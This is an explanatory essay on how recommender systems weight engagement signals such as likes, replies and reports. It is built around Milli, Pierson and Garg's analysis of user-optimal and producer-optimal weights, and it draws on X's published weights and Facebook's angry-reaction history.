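# How to weight engagement signals in recommender systems: the analysis by Milli, Pierson and Garg

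## What are ranking weights, and what does the paper ask about them?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. The items might be posts in a social feed, short videos or products in an online shop. Most large systems predict several things a user might do with each item, such as clicking on it, liking it or replying to it. These behaviours are called engagement signals. The system multiplies each prediction by a number called a weight, adds up the results and sorts the items by the total.

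Employees set the weights and have had little theory to help them. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, asked which weights would be best, and for whom. Users want the items they value near the top. Producers (the news outlets, political parties and video makers whose items fill the feed) want their items ranked high without too much effort, so weights that suit users may not suit them.

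### From predictions to a ranking

The general formula is short. If a system predicts $k$ signals for an item, writes $y_j$ for the prediction of signal $j$ and gives that signal the weight $w_j$, the item's score is

$$\text{score} = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + \dots + w_k y_k .$$

Milli and colleagues illustrate it with a formula from leaked TikTok documents, which the New York Times reported on in 2021:

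$$P(\text{like})\,w_{\text{like}} + P(\text{comment})\,w_{\text{comment}} + E[\text{playtime}]\,w_{\text{playtime}} + P(\text{play})\,w_{\text{play}}$$

$P(\text{like})$ is the probability that this user will like this video, and $E[\text{playtime}]$ is the time the user is expected to spend watching it. A machine-learning model trained on past behaviour supplies all four predictions, but not the weights. Two platforms with identical predictions and different weights would show the same person different feeds.

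### The weights X has published

Twitter released the weights on its ten signals in 2023. Such figures date quickly because platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out. Twitter had already changed its file once by the time the institute wrote.

The platform, now called X, has since published much more. The overview in xAI's *x algorithm*, the public code for X's "For You" feed, describes the final score as a weighted combination of the engagement probabilities that a model named Phoenix predicts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reports that X released the working weights on 13 August 2026. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also lists the parameters that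 weight the signals as part of that release.

In August, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. X has changed some of its weights since. The December figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

| Signal | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
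| Reply to an original post by a mutual follower | 20 | 20 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, because doubling every weight doubles every score without changing the order. This makes changes to individual weights easy to misread. The penalty for "not interested" grew by 29% between August and December, but the weight on a like grew by 42%, so the penalty fell from 86.4 to 78.7 times the weight on a like. It rose relative to the weight on copying the link, which did not change.

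People outside the company cannot check that the live feed uses the published numbers, as several Slashdot commenters immediately objected. Mick also found that at least one switch in the ranking is missing from the public code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, lists several adjustments that X makes after computing the weighted sum. For instance, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, and lowers the scores of the second and later posts by any one author. In October Elon Musk, who owns X, announced two further changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. The December release still weighted predicted signals.

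### Probabilities, not counts

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. A claim that spread soon after the August release, that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore wrong. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a long comment in X's code that explains the mistake.

An example with invented probabilities shows how the sum works. One viewer could see either of two posts, and only four signals count.

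| Signal | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% | 0.0400 | 3% | 0.0150 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.0200 | 2% | 0.1000 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.1% | 0.0200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.0117 | 0.02% | −0.0468 |
| Score | | | 0.0683 | | 0.0882 |

Post B ranks first because of the weight on replies, even though the viewer is far more likely to like post A and four times as likely to report post B. If X cut that weight from 5 to 1, post A would rank first, with a score of 0.0523 to post B's 0.0082.

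The comment in the code gives another reason not to read the weights as a measure of how much X values each action. Rare actions need larger weights than common ones because their tiny probabilities would otherwise barely affect the score. Part of the gap between the weights of 0.5 for a like and 20 for a copied link therefore reflects how seldom people copy links. The rest may reflect a judgement that copying a link is a better signal, but the weights alone don't show how much each reason contributes. Weights on signals measured in different units can't be compared directly either. X gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much to a score as a like that is certain to happen.

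### Facebook's angry reaction

The best-known case of a weight causing harm comes from Facebook. When the company added emoji reactions to the thumbs-up, it gave each one, including the angry face, five times the weight of a thumbs-up. Evidence then built up that the high weight on the angry reaction was increasing misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Facebook cut that weight to four, then to one and a half, and finally to zero. Milli and colleagues take this history from a 2021 Washington Post report by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus.

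Once Facebook set the weight on angry reactions to zero, predicting that someone would react angrily to a post no longer raised its ranking, but didn't lower it either. A negative weight, like those X now puts on mutes and reports, would have lowered it. Facebook reached zero after several attempts, each a guess that it corrected after seeing the results. Producers also noticed the weights, and political parties in Europe told Facebook that its ranking had pushed them towards negative messages.

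### How staff choose weights

Product and engineering teams usually choose the weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. In an A/B test, the platform gives one random group of users the new weights and another the old ones, then compares how the two groups behave.

Platforms can't test every combination of weights. Twitter used ten signals in 2023, and with only five candidate values for each weight, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million. Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can be fixed, but that still leaves almost two million combinations. Each would need its own group of users and enough time to show an effect. Even then, a test may miss important changes in what producers do, because they often take longer to adapt to new weights than a typical test lasts.

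Surveys and experiments can narrow the choice of weights if they measure the right thing. Milli and colleagues cite a leaked Facebook document as an example of a platform measuring how much users value different interactions. But the sentence they quote describes experiments that "measure value to the originator/producer" of the content. Producers and users overlap on Facebook, where the producer is often an ordinary user who likes getting comments from friends. The paper's question about users, however, concerns the value of content to the person viewing it. Measuring how much someone who posts a photograph values a comment on it doesn't show how much the photograph is worth to a person who scrolls past it.

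Some researchers would stop using hand-set weights altogether. Milli had earlier worked with Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt on estimating a user's underlying value for an item directly from behaviour, so that the link between signals and value is learned from data. In the 2023 paper, she and her colleagues say simple weights remain widespread because staff can understand and deliberately change them, and because the automated methods generally cannot account for producers who change their behaviour in response.

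### Three properties of a signal

Milli, Pierson and Garg propose comparing signals on three properties before testing any weights. All three properties depend on the meaning of "value", which they define as how much the user would value an item on reflection rather than on impulse.

A signal's value-faithfulness is how much more likely it is on an item the user values more than on one the user values less. Suppose a reader clicks on 30% of the articles she would be glad to have read and 28% of those she would regret, but likes 8% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. The gap is two percentage points for clicks and seven for likes, so likes are more value-faithful, even though she clicks far more often.

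A faithful signal can still be hard to predict. In the paper, noise means the variance of the system's prediction, which comes from limited training data, not from the user being fickle. An online shop sees many clicks for every purchase, so its model has much more data for predicting clicks. Milli, Pierson and Garg give the example of Netflix, which came to rely more on what people watched and less on their ratings because viewing data was more plentiful.

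Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for a producer to raise a signal without improving the item. Clicks have little of it, since a misleading headline is very easy to write. YouTube gave this as a reason for relying less on views and more on likes and dislikes. Replies can also be easy to inflate, and X has begun to address that without changing their weight. According to Mick, it now labels posts that fish for replies. Under X's description of the label, predicted replies will not count towards such a post's rank, though the public code does not show whether this rule is already in force.

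Choosing weights is often hard because no single signal is best on all three properties. In a shop, a purchase is probably the most faithful signal and the hardest to fake, but it is also the rarest and so the noisiest. The paper analyzes mathematically how far a designer should trade one property against another.

### The paper and its two versions

Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg wrote the first version at Cornell Tech and released it in May 2023. It was theoretical. They modeled one user and two competing producers, proved results about the best weights for each side, and applied those results to three platforms as illustrations. They proposed plausible orderings for the three properties, rather than measuring them on these platforms, and worked out what would follow.

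For Twitter, Milli, Pierson and Garg assumed that likes were the most faithful, most robust and least noisy signal, followed by retweets and then replies. They put retweets below likes because people often retweet a post with a comment attacking it. Under these assumptions, the best weights for users must follow the same order. Similar reasoning put likes above comments for TikTok, but gave no order for online shops because the most faithful signal there was also the noisiest.

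X's weights of August 2026 are in the opposite order, with replies at 5, reposts at 1 and likes at 0.5. This doesn't prove either ordering wrong, because Milli, Pierson and Garg offered theirs only as an illustration, X may be aiming at something other than what users value on reflection, and X's weights also compensate for how rare a signal is. But the difference does show how little reasoning about the signals can settle without data. The paper's revised version of December 2024 replaced the three illustrations with a trial of the method on data from Facebook.

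In both versions only the producers act strategically. They see the weights and decide how much effort to put into raising each signal. The user in the model may fall for a misleading headline, but never clicks, likes or holds back to influence what the system shows next. Real users sometimes do. The Knight First Amendment Institute advised Twitter's users that they could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they did not want, because negative feedback carried such a high weight. A user who marks a post "not interested" for that purpose is partly instructing the system, which the model does not account for.

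## Which weights are best for users?

Milli and colleagues first answer this question for producers who don't try to inflate their signals. The best weights depend on both how faithful each signal is and how well the system predicts it. Putting a heavy weight on even the most faithful signal adds error to the ranking if the system predicts that signal badly. Their first theorem gives the exact balance between faithfulness and prediction error.

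### One user and two items

In the model, one user would value one of two items more on reflection. The system has to rank them using only its predictions. Its prediction of signal $j$ for item $i$ is

$$y_j(i) = v(i) + b_j(i) + \xi_j(i) .$$

The value of the item to the user, $v(i)$, is the same for every signal, but the bias $b_j(i)$ is specific to the signal. For example, a post with a teasing headline has a large bias for clicks and perhaps none for likes. The last term, $\xi_j(i)$, is noise, which is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $\sigma_j^2$ and independent across signals and items.

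Call the better item 1 and the worse one −1. The value-faithfulness of signal $j$ is the expected gap between its two predictions:

$$VF_j = \big[v(1) + b_j(1)\big] - \big[v(-1) + b_j(-1)\big] .$$

The model assumes that this gap is positive for every signal. If users report the worse item more often, the designer can use the absence of a report as the signal, which has the same effect as giving reports a negative weight.

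The biases can be any number, so $VF_j$ can be large for a signal that has little to do with value. The term $v(i)$ only determines which item counts as better. A platform therefore can't tell how faithful a signal is from engagement data alone, and has to find out separately which items its users valued.

User utility is the probability that the better of two items ranks first, so ranking a worthless post above a superb one counts the same as misordering two posts of nearly equal value.

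### Deriving the best weights

The better item ranks first when its score is higher, so the difference between the two scores decides everything. On average the better item leads by $\sum_j w_j VF_j$. Each signal adds an error with variance $w_j^2\sigma_j^2$ to each item's score, which gives the difference a variance of $2\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2$. Since the errors are normal, the probability that the difference is positive is

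$$U(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j VF_j}{\sqrt{2\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. It always rises with $x$, so the best weights are those that make the fraction as large as possible.

A change of variables finishes the proof. Let $u_j = w_j\sigma_j$ and $z_j = VF_j/\sigma_j$. Apart from the constant $\sqrt{2}$, the fraction becomes

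$$\frac{\sum_j u_j z_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}},$$

which is the length of the vector $z$ times the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $z$. The designer controls only $u$, and the cosine is largest when $u$ points in the same direction as $z$. So $w_j\sigma_j$ must be proportional to $VF_j/\sigma_j$, or

$$w_j^* \propto \frac{VF_j}{\sigma_j^2} .$$

This is Theorem 4.1: the user-optimal weight on a signal is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its variance. Putting these weights back into the formula for user utility gives

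$$U^* = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{VF_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

This expression implies Theorem 4.2, which states that the best achievable utility rises when any signal becomes more faithful and falls when any signal becomes noisier. Milli and colleagues prove the theorem by noting that either change has the same effect under every fixed set of weights, and therefore under the best set. The expression also implies that adding a signal never hurts users in this model, however noisy the signal is, provided its weight follows the formula.

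When the measurement errors are uncorrelated, the weights above are exactly those in the linear discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher developed in 1936. It combines several measurements into the one score that best separates two groups. The theorem's contribution is to apply Fisher's result to ranking weights.

### Why a less faithful signal can deserve more weight

One of the paper's simulations has two signals, clicking on an item and recommending it to someone else. Clicks have a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 0.1, and recommendations have a value-faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 2. The units are arbitrary, since a value-faithfulness of 3 can't be a difference between two probabilities.

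Dividing faithfulness by variance gives 10 for clicks and 1.5 for recommendations. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.87 and 0.13. The table compares them with four other choices, using the formula for user utility.

| Choice of weights | Click | Recommend | Better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-optimal | 0.87 | 0.13 | 99.6% |
| Clicks only | 1 | 0 | 98.7% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 97.5% |
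| Proportional to faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.75 | 95.2% |
| Recommendations only | 0 | 1 | 93.3% |

Weighting by faithfulness alone produces almost fourteen times as many mistakes as the best weights do. It does worse even than ignoring recommendations altogether.

The gap between the two items is three times as large for recommendations as for clicks, but predictions of recommendations are so noisy that they often hide it. The difference between two click predictions has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a gap of 1 is more than two standard deviations. The standard deviation for recommendations is 2, so a gap of 3 is one and a half standard deviations. Predicted clicks therefore identify the better item more reliably, even though recommendations would be more informative if the system could predict them accurately.

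Clicks have 87% of the weight but provide only 69% of the better item's expected lead. A signal's contribution to that lead is its weight times its gap, which is 0.87 for clicks and 0.39 for recommendations.

### Using rankings instead of measurements

A designer who can't measure faithfulness and variance may still be able to rank signals by them. If one signal is both more faithful and less noisy than another, it gets the higher weight under the formula. If it is more faithful but noisier, either signal could deserve more weight, and the designer can't tell which without measuring.

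The 2023 version of the paper applied this rule to guessed rankings for three kinds of platform. The last row shows how many of the six possible orders of three weights remain.

| | Online shop | TikTok | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most to least faithful | order, add to cart, click | like, comment, play | like, retweet, reply |
| Most to least noisy | order, add to cart, click | comment, like, play | reply, retweet, like |
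| What the rule implies | nothing | like above comment | like above retweet above reply |
| Orders left to test | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The rule is most useful where the faithful signals are also common, as the paper assumes for Twitter. Even when the rule gives a complete order of the weights, it doesn't determine how far apart they should be.

In 2023 Twitter weighted retweets above likes, the reverse of the order Milli and colleagues found. According to Social Media Today, a like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, while a reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. X has kept that order in 2026, but it now scores quotes, which add a comment to the shared post, separately from plain reposts. Twitter's list counted both as retweets, including the hostile comments that led Milli and colleagues to rank retweets below likes. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights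 highlight key posting strategies*, reported that in August 2026 X gave quotes a weight of about 5 and reposts a weight of 1.

Part of the disagreement may come from the paper's assumption that rarer signals are noisier. That is plausible for errors relative to the size of the prediction, but the formula uses absolute variance. Suppose a system predicts each action from the share of 10,000 past viewers who took it, and 3% liked a post while 0.3% replied. The typical error is about 6% of the predicted like rate and 18% of the predicted reply rate, but the reply prediction has only a tenth of the absolute variance because the reply rate is so small. Replies would then be less noisy in the model's sense, but probably also less faithful, since a rare action can't produce a large gap in probability. With both differences, the rule would not rank Twitter's signals.

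In this example, the best weight on a signal depends mainly on its percentage gap. If likes and replies are both a third more likely on the better post, their best weights are almost equal, even though likes are ten times as common. The formula supports X's practice of giving rare actions larger weights only if the predictions for rare actions are nearly as accurate, relative to their size, as those for common ones. X's August ratio of ten to one would be best for users here only if the percentage gap for replies were about ten times the gap for likes. X's models pool data across posts, so their errors will follow a different pattern. Outsiders can't check this without X's predictions and a measure of what its users value.

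### When the formula fails

In this model, weights matter to users only because of noise. If the system had unlimited data and made no errors, any positive weights would put the better item first, because every signal is assumed to favour it.

Real feeds contain pairs of items for which that assumption is false. For example, a reader might have a 40% chance of clicking on a gossip story and a 2% chance of liking it. For a careful report that she would value more, the chances are 20% and 10%. With equal weights, the gossip story ranks first, by 0.42 to 0.30, even if all four predictions are perfect. The report ranks first only if a like has more than two and a half times the weight of a click. More data would not help, and more accurate predictions of anger presumably would not have solved Facebook's problem with the angry reaction either.

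Milli and colleagues tested part of this problem in simulations with many items, only some of which the user valued. They replaced user utility with the probability that a randomly chosen valued item ranks above a randomly chosen unvalued one, a measure known as AUC. When all valued items had the same average predictions, the formula's weights closely matched the weights that maximised AUC. This is expected because every pair of a valued and an unvalued item then resembles the pair in the theorem.

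The formula's weights no longer matched the best ones when valued items differed from one another. The average click prediction for a valued item now ranged from 0 to 2, and the average recommendation prediction from 2 to 4. The overall averages were still 1 and 3, so the formula still gave weights of 0.87 for clicks and 0.13 for recommendations. Calculating AUC from these distributions gives best weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. Recommendations deserve more weight than before because some valued items now attract hardly more clicks than unvalued ones, while all of them still attract clearly more recommendations.

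In this case, the formula's weights do only slightly worse than the best ones, ordering 96.9% of pairs correctly instead of 97.7%. A designer could close most of that gap by counting the differences between valued items as additional noise, which changes the formula's weights to 0.73 and 0.27. But the simulation is fairly mild, because it does not include the gossip story and no valued item has a lower average click prediction than the unvalued items.

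The theorem also assumes that errors in predicting clicks are unrelated to errors in predicting recommendations. This assumption is doubtful when one model predicts every signal from the same data, as X's Phoenix does. If the model overestimates how much a user likes football, it will probably overestimate her clicks, likes and replies on football posts.

Fisher's method can handle this by multiplying the vector of gaps by the inverse of the full covariance matrix, which captures how errors vary together, instead of dividing each gap by its own variance. In the click and recommendation example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors cuts the best weight on recommendations from 0.13 to 0.05. Above a correlation of about 0.67, the weight becomes negative, even though recommendations are the more faithful signal. The recommendation prediction is then most useful for correcting the click prediction,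 because subtracting some of the former cancels part of the error they share.

The ordering rule can also fail with three signals. Suppose likes have a gap of 1.1 and a variance of 1, while replies have a gap of 1 and a variance of 1.1. Likes are better on both counts, so under the rule they should get more weight. But suppose we add reposts, which have the same gap and variance as likes, and the errors on likes and reposts have a correlation of 0.9. These two signals are nearly duplicates, so they roughly split the weight that one would have had alone. Likes and reposts each get a weight of 0.58, while replies get 0.91.

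### Learning the weights from data

Some platforms avoid these assumptions by learning weights from their results. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) treat a set of weights as an action that earns a reward, such as long-term retention or growth. ShareChat, the platform in their study, randomly varies its weights and records the resulting reward. To estimate how well a new way of choosing weights would have done, the method counts a recorded result more heavily if the new way would have chosen those weights more often than the platform did. These estimates are unreliable when few records are relevant, so the method maximises a cautious lower bound on the reward. In live tests on two platforms, each with more than 160 million monthly users, it outperformed existing alternatives on several key metrics.

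This approach does not require estimating faithfulness or variance, and correlated errors or unusual items affect the weights through the rewards they produce. But the weights are best only for whatever the reward measures. Retention, for example, counts people who return to an app out of habit as well as people who return because they value what they see. Milli and colleagues' formula needs a measure of what users value on reflection, which a platform's usual metrics do not record.

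Newer systems also move away from using the same weights for everyone. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a method at Pinterest that chooses weights separately for each request. *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* (2026) proposes learning how the weights should vary with context when a public broadcaster chooses which titles to show. Such methods could help if some users often click on things they don't value while others rarely do, but the weights they choose still depend on the reward they learn from.

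The choice of target matters even when the measure of success is the same. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) trains a personalised combination of signals to maximise AUC, the measure used in the many-item simulations. In that paper, the items that should rank high are those the user bought, liked or watched for a long time, whereas in the simulations they are those the user values.

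Staff can also set the goal and automate the search for weights. *ACT* (2025) searches a grid of weights for combinations that keep chosen metrics within set limits, and can repeat the search daily as behaviour changes. In two systems from November 2026, people still set the ranking weights. *SurvEval* (2026) calls them "manually specified", and *ReAlign* (2026) describes them as encoding "product-level preferences". Both systems automatically give noisier signals less influence during training, but keep that adjustment separate from the ranking weights. Under Theorem 4.1, any noise that remains in the predictions after training should lower the ranking weights as well.

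## What changes when producers game the signals?

Producers who know or guess the weights can raise their scores without making anything that users value more. When Milli and colleagues add this behaviour to their model, producers spend effort on manipulation, but the best weights for users stay the same. This result assumes that manipulation takes the same effort for every producer and that no producer gains by outscoring a better rival.

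### How producers have reacted

The fullest evidence comes from Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed, which was meant to reward "meaningful social interactions". Drawing on leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that Facebook's internal point system gave a significant comment 30 times as many points as a like. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading best. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things "almost all white people" say, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

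Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents, but that "you use what works".

All of these producers had reasons to complain. BuzzFeed's traffic, for example, had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. An outside analysis only partly supports their complaints. According to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender found that negative posts by Polish parties spread better after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had already turned negative in 2015, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive after the change. Batorski studied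 only official party pages, and Facebook's report did not name the party that described its shift, so his findings don't refute that party's account.

Producers also react to weights they have misunderstood. In 2012 YouTube switched from favouring videos that attracted clicks to favouring those that kept people watching. Some creators shortened their videos so that viewers would be more likely to finish them, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube warned that these tactics might backfire.

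### Adding effort to the model

In the full model, producer $i$ chooses an effort $e_j(i)$ for each signal. The effort adds directly to the prediction $y_j(i)$ but leaves the item's value $v(i)$ unchanged. It costs the producer

$$c(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{\mathsf T}Ae = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j A_{jj}e_j^2 ,$$

where $A_{jj}$ is the strategy-robustness of signal $j$. Doubling the effort on a signal quadruples its cost. Ranking first is worth 1 to a producer and ranking second is worth nothing, so a producer's payoff is its chance of ranking first minus its cost.

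Let $D$ be the better item's expected lead in score, including the effects of both producers' efforts. The difference in noise between the two scores has the same normal distribution as before, with variance $2w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w$ in matrix notation, and $f$ is its density. A little more effort on signal $j$ raises a producer's chance of winning at the rate $f(D)\,w_j$, whether it is extending a lead or closing a gap. The cost rises at the rate $A_{jj}e_j$. At a best choice the two rates are equal, so both producers choose

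$$e_j = \frac{f(D)\,w_j}{A_{jj}} .$$

Since the two efforts are equal, they cancel in the difference between the scores, and $D$ is just the lead without any gaming, $w\cdot VF$. This gives Proposition 5.1:

$$e^*(1) = e^*(-1) = f(w\cdot VF)\,A^{-1}w .$$

An equilibrium is a pair of efforts where neither producer would gain by changing only their own. Economists already knew that two unequal contestants can end up making equal efforts, as *Player strength and effort in contests* notes. Milli and colleagues build on the theory of rank-order tournaments, in which the prize depends on who comes first, not by how much.

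Producers' efforts to game the signals cancel out, so the better item ranks first exactly as often as it would if nobody gamed them. Under Corollary 5.1, the best weights for users are therefore still faithfulness divided by variance, and strategy-robustness makes no difference to users. A shop could weight an easily faked click as heavily as a hard-to-fake purchase if the two were equally faithful and equally noisy.

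### What gaming costs producers

Exactly one producer ranks first, so the average chance of winning is always one half. Effort can't raise that average, and each producer makes the effort only to keep up with the other. Subtracting the equilibrium cost gives producer welfare:

$$W = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,f(w\cdot VF)^2\,w^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}w .$$

The producer-optimal weights minimize the second term (Proposition 5.2). They have no simple formula, so Milli and colleagues find them numerically. Theorem 5.1 describes how the best achievable welfare changes with each property of a signal. The table compares these results with those for users.

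| If a signal has more | Best user utility | Best producer welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Value-faithfulness | rises | rises |
| Noise | falls | can rise or fall |
| Strategy-robustness | stays the same | rises |

Strategy-robustness helps producers because manipulation takes more effort, so both producers do less of it. Faithfulness helps because it widens the gap between the two items' scores before any manipulation, and a small amount of manipulation is unlikely to change the order when the gap is wide.

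Noise has two opposite effects. When predictions are very noisy, luck mostly decides the ranking and effort achieves little. When they are quite accurate, the better item is almost sure to win, and again a small push achieves little. Effort pays best in between. With a single signal whose faithfulness and robustness are both 1, the formulas give these results:

| Variance of the signal | Effort by each producer | Producer welfare | Better item ranks first |
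|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.497 | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.471 | 84.1% |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.493 | 62.4% |

These figures come from inserting the normal density into the formula for $W$. The expanded version in the paper's appendix has the wrong constants, although none of the qualitative results depends on them. The correct expansion is

$$W = \frac12 - \frac{w^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}w}{8\pi\,w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(w\cdot VF)^2}{2\,w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w}\right).$$

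In the one-signal example, welfare is lowest when the variance is exactly 0.5. Raising the variance from 0.5 to 5 helps producers, who waste less effort, but makes the ranking little better than random for users.

The best weights for users and producers can also differ when every signal is equally noisy. Suppose clicks and likes both have a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 0.5, but likes are four times as costly to fake ($A = 4$ against $A = 1$). Users do best with equal weights, which put the better item first 92.1% of the time. Producers do best when likes have about 72% of the weight. Compared with equal weights, this cuts the cost of gaming by 23%, but puts the better item first only 90.2% of the time.

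### When the equilibrium breaks down

The proof of Proposition 5.1 has a gap. A producer's marginal benefit can equal its marginal cost at its worst choice as well as its best, so the proof has to check how the payoff curves at that point. Milli and colleagues use the same second-derivative matrix, $f'ww^{\mathsf T} - A$, for both producers, but it is correct only for the producer of the better item. The other producer's chance of winning is one minus the first one's, so its matrix is $-f'ww^{\mathsf T} - A$. Since $f'$ is negative when the better item leads, the first term of this matrix makes it harder for the point to be that producer's best choice, which an equilibrium requires.

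The sign matters because an extra unit of effort hardly changes the weaker producer's chances when it is far behind, but changes them a great deal when it has nearly caught up. A small effort may therefore be better for that producer than slightly more or slightly less, yet worse than a much larger one.

When the one-signal example has almost no noise, the paper's formula does not give an equilibrium. It has both producers making almost no effort, with welfare approaching its maximum of one half. But the weaker producer is only 1 behind, so it could overtake with effort that lowers its payoff by slightly more than ½, and winning would raise its payoff by 1. A numerical check with the paper's equations shows that overtaking becomes worthwhile once the variance of the signal falls below about 0.054, which is lower than every value in the table above.

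With no noise, this example becomes an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and the highest bid wins. In equilibrium, both producers choose their efforts at random. The weaker one usually gives up, but about 9% of the time it makes a large effort, and the better one sometimes spends effort in case the weaker one does. Producer welfare is about 0.457, lower than anywhere in the table. Users also lose, even though both producers face the same costs, because the better item ranks first only 93% of the time, whereas without gaming it always would.

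The leap doesn't pay if overtaking costs more than the prize. With one signal and very little noise, this requires

$$\tfrac{1}{2}A\,VF^2 > 1 .$$

The paper's default simulation settings, with a faithfulness of 1.75 and a robustness of 1 for each signal, meet this requirement because the cost of overtaking is at least 1.53, so the low-noise result holds. Where it fails, a designer could protect users by choosing a signal that is harder to fake, even though Corollary 5.1 implies that this choice would not affect them.

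Contest theorists have known about this condition for decades. Lazear and Rosen (1981), whose model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* is the closest to that of Milli and colleagues, warned in a footnote that an equilibrium in which nobody randomises exists only if luck matters enough. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, found no symmetric equilibrium of that kind when contests involve little risk. Che and Gale (2000), in *Difference-Form Contests and the Robustness of All-Pay Auctions*, studied contests whose outcome depends on the difference between efforts, with uniform instead of normal noise. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* studies a related family of contests and reports that some players randomise when noise is small, and that the outcome comes to resemble an all-pay auction as noise disappears.

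### When gaming is cheaper for some producers

The assumption that all producers face equal costs is a strong one. A newspaper with a reputation to protect loses more from a misleading headline than an anonymous page does, and some producers are better at provocation than others. Poland's far-right Confederation party did not share the other parties' complaints about Facebook. "I think we are good with emotional messages," the head of its social media team said in the article that Stars and Stripes carried. The party had only 11 seats in parliament but the largest Facebook following of any party in the country, perhaps partly because its supporters were young.

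When producers face different costs of gaming, their efforts no longer cancel. Suppose there is one signal with a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and the producer of the better item does not game it. The rival can game it at half the usual cost, with $A = 0.5$. Under the paper's equations, the rival's best effort is about 0.78, which removes most of the better item's lead of 1. The better item's chance of ranking first falls from 84% to 59%. If its producer also games the signal, at the normal cost of $A = 1$, that chance rises only to 75%.

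Strategy-robustness now matters to users. If the designer replaced this signal with one that was equally faithful and noisy but ten times as hard for the rival to fake, and the other producer stayed honest, the better item would rank first 83% of the time. The user-optimal formula treats the two signals the same because it doesn't include robustness.

More accurate predictions can harm users in this situation. If the variance of the signal falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the better producer stays honest, the rival benefits from faking enough engagement to overtake it, and the better item ranks first only 13% of the time, compared with 99.9% without gaming. An accurate system also measures the faked engagement accurately, so the rival's effort makes a win nearly certain. Milli and colleagues cite a result by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg that noisier signals can lead to better outcomes when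 some people can game them more easily than others.

To allow for such differences, a designer would have to know how difficult each signal is to fake, and for whom. Milli and colleagues consider robustness perhaps the hardest of the three properties to estimate, because producers' tactics change as they learn from one another. They suggest estimating it from interviews with producers and knowledge of the field. Their trial on Facebook data did not test how producers would respond.

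### When effort improves the item

Producers can also raise engagement by making something better. Milli and colleagues, whose model treats effort as waste, acknowledge that their result for users would not hold if effort improved the item. Lazear and Rosen's model of tournaments has almost the same equation for effort, but there the effort is productive. An employer offers a larger prize for first place so that workers invest more in their skills.

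The model would also need a new definition of user utility. The current one measures how often the better item ranks first, so it would show no gain if both producers improved their items equally, even though the user would have two better items to choose from. A measure that included item quality could favour weights that encourage competition.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who each choose how much to invest in quality and how much to use gaming tricks. Both raise engagement, but tricks raise it with less effort. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and they skip an item if the tricks outweigh its quality. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would not skip.

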